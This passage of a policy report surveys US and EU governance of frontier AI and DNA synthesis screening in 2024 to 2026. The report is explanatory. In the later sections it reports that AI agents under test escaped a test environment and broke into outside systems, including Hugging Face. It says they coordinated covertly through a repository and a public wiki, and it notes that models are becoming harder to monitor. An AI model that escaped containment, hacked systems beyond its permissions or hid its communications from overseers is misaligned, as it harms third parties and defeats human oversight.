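CAISI gets access to American models through voluntary agreements. The institute signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Those agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on testing models and reducing risks. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

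Testing before release can find a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. But a company may decline to sign an agreement with CAISI, and CAISI cannot fine a developer or delay a release over what it finds. A company that declined in this period had no federal duty to test its models, unlike one that refuses to sign the EU's Code of Practice.

### DNA screening: the 2024 framework

The government had more influence over a later step in making a biological weapon. Researchers routinely order custom DNA online from companies that synthesise it, and can assemble the pieces into genes or even a virus's complete genome. Some laboratories now own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on site.

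Biden's AI executive order had called for a system to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. On 29 April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which asked suppliers to screen both the order and the customer. Suppliers were to compare every stretch of 200 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, with "sequences of concern" from regulated pathogens and toxins (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). If an order matched, the supplier had to check that the customer had a legitimate use for it. From October 2026, the stretch would shrink to 50 nucleotides, and suppliers would also have to look for other sequences known to make an organism more harmful, even if that organism was not regulated. Makers of benchtop synthesis machines were to build in similar screening, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health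 Security's *FAQs*.

Suppliers did not have to follow the framework, but researchers who spent federal life-science money could buy only from those that did. A supplier that refused could still sell to other customers. The first requirements took effect on 26 April 2025 (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*).

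### A 90-day deadline and a 15-month delay

Nine days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025). Most of it restricts "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more dangerous. Section 4(b) gave the science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the DNA framework. Section 5 called for two things within 180 days: a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, and a proposal for any legislation needed to do so.

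Under Section 7, an institution that broke the rules could lose its current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Funding agreements would also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue a violator under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

The deadline passed without a new framework. On ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the federal health preparedness agency, researchers could read only that officials would revise or replace the old one. The White House finally issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear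 Threat Initiative, and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, describe the main changes:

| Subject | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Length screened | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Proof that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | Screening by a system that NIST has verified; a public list of approved suppliers |
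| Benchtop machines | Makers should build in screening | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities; suppliers report unresolved concerns |

Suppliers must also keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers with simulated attacks. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days and will be in full force in October 2027.

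Verification is an improvement, since a supplier's own statement does not show that its software works. But the policy covers only buyers with federal life-science funding. A university laboratory with a federal grant must order a viral gene from an approved supplier, while a privately funded start-up can order the same gene from anyone. The public list of approved suppliers may even help a malicious buyer find one that is not on it. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post from the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, includes among its goals for 2030 that attackers should not easily be able to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

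Scientists raised other problems in 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese article based on coverage in the journal *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that someone could split an order into short pieces and buy them from several companies. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted whether NIST would have the money to do so much work so quickly.

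Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without a treaty. That seems plausible for companies with many American customers, but not for those that sell mainly elsewhere.

### The bills in Congress

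Only Congress can require every supplier to screen. Three bills were before it in late 2026, and none had become law.

On 29 January, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3741, the U.S. Congress' *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States, regardless of who funds the research. Suppliers would have to screen sequences and customers, and a shared system would look for dangerous orders split between companies, the weakness Esvelt identified. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals. The Attorney General could sue individuals who violate the rules for up to $500,000 and companies for up to $750,000. The bill went to the Senate commerce committee.

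A House bill on synthesis security, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. H.R. 3029 has advanced furthest but would do the least. It would direct NIST to research better screening methods, with $5 million a year authorised from 2027 to 2031. The House passed it on 20 July, and its supporters emphasised that it creates no new regulation (Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, 2026). The Senate received it on 21 July and sent it to committee (BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*).

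Any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. NTI already assumes that S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 will lapse, and wants their sponsors to agree on a single bill for the next Congress.

Some of the largest companies that would have to comply with S. 3741 support it. Twist Bioscience, Integrated DNA Technologies and Ginkgo Bioworks endorsed the bill, according to Senator Cotton's office. Companies that already pay for screening compete with others that skip it, so they have a commercial reason to want one rule for everyone. This is also why critics worry about regulatory capture, in which established firms shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals.

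In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue that uniform standards would prevent regulatory capture rather than cause it. They cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and expect a similar result in the United States. Such figures depend heavily on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. The argument about small firms is easier to accept, because free screening software exists and the main remaining cost is checking the orders it flags.

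### Why screen DNA as well as models?

An attacker who bypasses a model's safeguards, for instance by switching to an open-weight model, may still need physical DNA. A synthesis company that screens orders can block an order whichever AI model the customer used, if any. Hovde and colleagues describe screening as a way to keep dangerous pathogens from moving "from digital design to physical reality".

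Screening has gaps that controls on AI models can help fill. It does not cover chemical or nuclear weapons, or pathogens grown from natural samples. A model might also design a harmful protein whose DNA does not closely resemble anything on the list, or help a buyer invent a convincing reason for an order. Developers can train their models to refuse such requests and monitor for users who make them. Screening systems will also have to improve as design tools do, and NTI wants NIST to test these systems against AI-designed sequences.

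### California's SB 53

California enacted the first US statute on how frontier developers manage weapons risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The act covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Later fine-tuning by the developer counts towards the total. If a developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk under the EU AI Act but would fall outside the California act.

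SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things:

- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
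- evades the control of its developer or user.

Information from a model does not count if people can find it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This protects developers from blame when a model repeats a textbook. It could also create disputes, because much of a model's usefulness to an attacker may come from selecting public information and fitting it to a particular problem.

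Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, uses outside assessors and decides whether to release a model. The framework also addresses risks from using models inside the company, which most of China's rules on services offered to the public do not cover. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

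When the company releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

The framework must explain how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by outsiders or its own staff, but SB 53 does not specify any level of protection. If a company promises that two employees must approve every copy of its weights and then lets one engineer copy them alone, it has broken its own framework and can be fined. A rival that never made this promise could do the same without violating SB 53. The EU's Code sets a minimum by describing the attackers that a signatory's defences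 must be able to stop.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model and nobody had yet been harmed, SB 53 would not require a report on that ground, but a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report the theft.

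Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, and only from large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. Penalties apply when a developer fails to provide required documents, makes false statements, fails to report an incident or violates its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so. SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. This may matter more than the fines, because outsiders would struggle to find out that a company had ignored its own framework.

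### New York and Illinois follow

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban and cuts the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

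Like SB 53, the RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, but its deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is much shorter, at 72 hours. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and the state has opened developer registration. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. They address the main weakness of the other two laws, which leave officials dependent on what companies and whistleblowers tell them. An auditor can check whether a company restricts access to its weights as it committed to do in its framework, but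 even a thorough audit cannot make up for weak commitments.

None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before release. A company with customers in all three states will probably write one framework and prepare to meet New York's 72-hour deadline in each.

### Can Washington override the states?

The Trump administration argues that a different AI law in every state would slow American companies down. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The Action Plan, published three weeks later, recommended withholding federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules.

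Trump went further on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Of the order's provisions, this one most directly threatens laws like SB 53, which consist largely of reporting and disclosure duties.

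An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would require an act of Congress, a court ruling or a rule from an agency that Congress has authorized to make it. The Federal Communications Commission regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, and its authority over AI developers is doubtful.

The order has had little visible effect on the three frontier laws. SB 53 took effect three weeks later and remained in force in late 2026. Hochul signed the RAISE Act the same month as the order, and Pritzker signed SB 315 seven months after it. The threat of lawsuits and lost funding may have discouraged other states from legislating or led to milder bills. New York's amendments are weak evidence of this, because AI companies had been lobbying against the original bill for months.

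SB 53 offers a less confrontational solution by letting California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The main frontier-AI bills in Congress in December 2026 would also leave stronger state laws in place, so developers could not count on Congress to free them from state requirements.

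## June to December 2026: the US returns to frontier-model security

For 15 months, the second Trump administration treated federal checks on frontier models mainly as a burden on American companies. That changed when models became very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported on 5 May that the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. Anthropic had already withheld one of them, Mythos, from the public for safety reasons. The pressure grew over the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that a model under test had broken into another company's systems.

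### What the June order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to PBS News' *Trump signs executive order*, he had cancelled a signing event planned for 21 May because he disliked an earlier draft, and told reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Much of the final text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is about defending computer networks. It directs agencies to strengthen federal systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

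Section 3, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the Department of War (formerly Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a testing process and a voluntary framework for developers.

The tests measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and both the process and the benchmarks are classified. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, designates models above a certain threshold as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

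Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help officials choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can secure critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, although news reports often describe the period as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October and to the public in November, officials could have access from 1 September. The banks and power companies could use the model in October to find and fix flaws in their own systems, before attackers could use it to look for the same flaws.

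The order gives the government no power to block a release. Under Section 3(c), the section cannot be read to authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A developer can refuse to take part, or release a model after officials have warned against it, without violating the order.

### A trigger based on hacking alone

The June order does not mention biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, which were central to Biden's order. It also gives no specific role to the Department of Energy, which Biden had put in charge of testing AI models for nuclear risks.

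The new trigger avoids one weakness of compute thresholds because officials measure what a model can do. Suppose one model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train and is excellent at breaking into networks, while another took 2 × 10^26 and is mediocre at it. Biden's order would have required a report only on the second, whereas Trump's order might cover only the first. But developers cannot check their own models against a secret threshold, so they have to ask officials.

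The trigger covers weapons risks only incidentally. A leading general-purpose model is likely to be good at both hacking and biology, so officials may get access to it, but the order does not tell them to ask it about pathogens or nerve agents. A specialised model that designs viruses but cannot write computer code would not qualify. The government could still test models for biological and chemical risks through CAISI's separate agreements with developers, which are also voluntary.

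Early access for defenders also suits cyber risks much better than biological ones. A bank that learns of a flaw in its software can often fix it within days or weeks. If a model makes it easier to produce a dangerous pathogen, hospitals cannot prepare a vaccine in the month before the model's release. Officials would need to persuade the developer to add safeguards or limit access, but the order does not describe a process for that.

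The order contains little on protecting the models themselves. It makes it US policy to protect American "ingenuity and intellectual property" from theft by adversaries, and it calls for safeguards against leaks and insiders when a company shares a model with the government. It sets no standard for how companies protect their weights the rest of the time. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could apply to someone who hacked a developer to steal a model, but only after the theft.

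### The unpublished August framework

The government met its deadline but did not publish the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The next day, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, reviewed the framework at the White House. Most public information about its contents comes from people familiar with that meeting. The table compares the order with these people's accounts, as reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) and *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026).

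| Subject | June order | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with advanced cyber capabilities, as determined by the NSA director | Closed, state-of-the-art models that present national security risks; no clear definition of either term |
| Open-weight models | No exclusion | Left out for now |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days before release, with the model as close to launch-ready as possible |
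| Who reviews the model | No single agency named | Officials from across the administration |
| Security during the review | "Appropriate" safeguards against leaks and insiders | High-security environment, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |

"National security risks" could include help with CBRN weapons, so the framework may be broader than the order, but nobody outside the process can tell without a definition. The limits on employees' access would reduce the chance that an insider copies the weights or misuses the model during the review, though they would apply for a month at most.

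Leaving out open-weight models is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. Nolan points out that the exclusion also applies to the models that worry Washington most, the open releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. A voluntary American framework would probably not have reached those companies anyway, but it could have reached American developers of open models. Some of these developers fear that customers will now prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

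Another weakness is timing, because a review of a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent accidents during development, such as OpenAI's summer incident, which involved an unreleased model. According to Nolan's account of a talk by the company's researchers, the incident began in early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They later shared partial attack methods and divided up the work, and the incident ended in a breach of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

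### Attempts to make the framework public

On 9 September, 28 organisations, including groups as far apart politically as Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but argued that it must disclose the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help them shape the market, and said Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

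CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed in September that the government had not released the text of the framework. That month, a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy produced 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, wrote that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, despite an agreement with the nonprofit.

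The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, and there was no sign of a public version by early December. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asks which models it covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters outside the United States because Britain's AISI tests American models and the EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send detailed reports to the AI Office. Companies could face conflicting demands if the framework restricted what they may show either body.

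### How voluntary is it?

The law firm Ropes & Gray calls the June order voluntary in form but argues in *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's benchmarks and a government-run review period. Later presidents or Congress could make that process compulsory more easily than they could create a new one.

Officials may already have put more pressure on companies than the order allows for. 高 reports that in mid-June the export control agency BIS sent Anthropic a directive that forced it to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. 高 also reports that at the end of June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved access case by case. Five Democratic senators then asked the White House for its testing criteria and the basis for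 restricting Anthropic's models.

If that account is right, the government can sometimes stop a release without a licensing system. Section 3(c) limits only how people may read that section, so officials keep their powers under export control law. But those powers are a poor substitute for a rule on dangerous models, because they concern foreign access and a company cannot know in advance what evidence would lead officials to use them. The directive's effect also seems to have been temporary or limited, since AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

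Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told 高 that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political concern. He calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Both criticisms concern secrecy as well as pressure, because an official's private request is much harder to challenge than a published standard.

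### The September order and the industry accord

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order and separately announced an agreement with the industry. The order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official federal usage. A White House *Fact Sheet* (2026) and news reports describe this as a change of terminology that places no new duties on developers. The new term covers ordinary AI systems, not only machines that surpass humans.

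By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Technical findings about a model are less useful to the public if political officials can influence them before publication.

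The agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from accessing outside systems in unintended ways.
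2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all these groups and makes sure that the company acts on them.

If a company's own tests showed that a new model could guide someone through making a nerve agent, the second team would check whether the company had added safeguards. The auditor would examine whether the tests and safeguards were adequate, and the board committee would receive the findings. Because the controls begin during training, they could also catch problems that a review 30 days before release would miss.

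The accord goes further on CBRN risks than the June order, though Mascellino's summary does not mention radiological or nuclear threats. The summary also includes no commitment to protect model weights. The duty to keep models from hacking other systems does not cover theft of the models themselves. The summary gives no level of biological or chemical capability at which a company must delay a release. The EU's Code at least requires companies to set such a level in advance.

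Nobody can fine a company for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sees the accord as the administration's decision to answer the summer's safety failures with self-regulation. The accord leaves open later laws or regulations.

### Three proposals in Congress

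By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer, an AI policy publication, discusses the proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

| Proposal | Form | Testing and standards | Power over releases |
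|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Revised bill with sponsors from both parties | Federal evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Proposed bill | Federal evaluations | Advanced models would need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside companies | Government could block dangerous models and require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

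The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. If a model attacked an organisation's network during testing, the organisation might therefore be able to recover its losses from the developer. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

The difference between requiring approval and having a power to block matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose evaluators find that a model answers difficult virology questions well, but they cannot tell whether a novice could use its help in a laboratory. A regulator whose approval is required can wait for better evidence, but one that has to intervene to stop a release may struggle to justify doing so, and the release may go ahead. Tests for weapons risks often produce unclear results like this, so the MONITOR Act would probably do more to delay dangerous models than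 a power to block would, but it would also delay harmless models more often.

Any of these laws would need reliable tests. In *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects to another proposed federal framework because there are no agreed methods for evaluating CBRN and cyber capabilities. It also criticises the plan to have CAISI develop these methods later with the companies it would evaluate. The lack of agreed methods is a real problem, but it also affects voluntary testing. It is a reason to require companies to run and report tests now and to leave the exact pass marks until later.

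Trahan has also argued that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it, rather than in the national security apparatus. The NSA's role under the June order makes sense for classified work on hacking. But a regulator that judges biological and chemical risks needs scientists from universities and health agencies, many of whom have no security clearance. Testing models for nuclear risks would still require classified expertise, so a civilian regulator could not do all its work in public.

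### Voluntary cooperation or mandatory testing

The administration's main argument for cooperation is speed. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump sees regulation as a threat to the American lead over China, and that the vice president also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. Officials had their framework ready in two months, while Congress has yet to pass any of the bills. A voluntary system can also change quickly as models improve, and companies may share early results more openly with officials who cannot punish them.

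Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a way to give customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and called it a start that the whole industry could accept (IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026)). 高 reports that Google prefers a middle course. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, has proposed an independent body, supported by the industry and supervised by the federal government, to verify companies' voluntary safety audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have used an alliance for open weights to oppose early restrictions on models, arguing that open models increase competition and help defenders.

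Anthropic wants mandatory testing, independent evaluation and government power to block high-risk models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". He warns that AI could advance enormously during the years Congress might take to pass a law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group that led the September letter, objects that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it.

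OpenAI also supports federal legislation, but wants it to replace state laws. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that the government has classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in CBRN defence that no company can match. This is a good argument for government testing, especially on nuclear risks, but it does not by itself show that federal law should override state laws. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strong as the state laws it replaced.

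The summer's incidents provide some evidence for both sides. Companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which suggests that cooperation can reveal problems. But Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's auditors and board committees might have helped those warnings reach someone willing to act, but only if the company had chosen independent people and listened to them.

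For weapons risks, the case for mandatory testing is stronger than the case for voluntary testing. A developer that releases a model early gets the revenue, while other people would bear most of the harm from an attack. Voluntary cooperation may be enough for companies that already test carefully, but a company that skips those tests to save time can stay out of a voluntary system.

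## August to December 2026: the EU begins to enforce its model rules

The EU already had the mandatory duties for developers that American critics of voluntary testing wanted. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the European Commission could not investigate or fine providers until 2 August 2026. Until then, the AI Office relied on informal talks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, calls the office's approach in that year very cooperative.

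The EU's new enforcement powers took effect days after OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. That incident has dominated the first months of enforcement, which have therefore focused much more on hacking and control of models than on weapons.

### What the Commission can do, and in what order

The Commission alone enforces the model rules, through the AI Office. Its powers also cover providers outside the EU that place models on the EU market.

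| Article | Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks |
| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When "necessary and appropriate" |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | For breaking the rules, giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access or ignoring a required measure |

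If the AI Office suspects that a company has underestimated how much its model could help someone make a pathogen, it can begin a "structured dialogue" with the company or immediately request the test results. The Office must state the request's legal basis and purpose and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. If the results do not settle the matter, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The company must provide access, for example through a programming interface, and the Office can also ask for source code.

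If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. The Commission may first hold another dialogue, where the company could offer to add filters or limit biology features to vetted laboratories. The Commission can make such promises binding and close the matter. If the company offers too little, the Commission can restrict the model or take it off the market. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let the company respond.

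The Commission can use some of its powers without first using the others. It could fine a company for a misleading answer without testing the model. Article 93 also does not explicitly require an evaluation before the Commission restricts or recalls a model, though a company would probably challenge an order made without one. But the Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation, so the number of qualified testers limits how often it can use that power.

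Reports differ on when a company that ignores a request can be fined. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that refusal alone can lead to a fine. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission first sends a second request, and a fine becomes possible if the company ignores that too.

### The first requests

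The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler. In an interview that Euractiv published on 26 August, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used the new powers for the first time that week, so the date of 29 August given in some reports cannot be right.

More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received information requests, according to a Commission spokesman (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The Commission did not name them. One strand of the requests covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. Euractiv connects the figure of more than 30 with the copyright questions, and Virkkunen said only that some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests. The number of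 companies that had to explain their security may therefore be much smaller than 30.

Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give to outside evaluators;
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

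Since Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty, the question about theft is the closest any of the three governments has come to using a binding law to check how developers protect their weights. A company that answers falsely can be fined.

Public accounts of the requests do not mention CBRN weapons. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. These may have covered weapons tests, since the duty to assess systemic risks covers them. *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (Xinhua, 2026), which summarises the Commission's announcement, lists cybersecurity, manipulation, loss of control and threats to fundamental rights as risks, but not weapons. The summer's break-ins probably explain why officials put hacking first, but companies' duties on CBRN risks are just as binding.

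### Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic

The August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were in contact with the office, and the Commission would not say at first whether they had received requests.

More incidents became public in September. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when. The date matters because Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks. If the incident qualified as serious, late reporting would be one of the easier breaches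 to prove, because the Commission would mainly need to show when OpenAI learned of the incident and when it reported it.

On 11 September Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models. Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls when discussing specific incidents.

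By mid-October Virkkunen had said publicly that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post based on a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent them after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests concerned the attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

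In November the Commission asked both companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessments and security (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. This difficulty would affect weapons safeguards too, because a developer that cannot follow what its model is doing may miss a user's attempt to get help with a pathogen.

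Formal investigations could open as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies.

### Does the Act cover a model that is still being tested?

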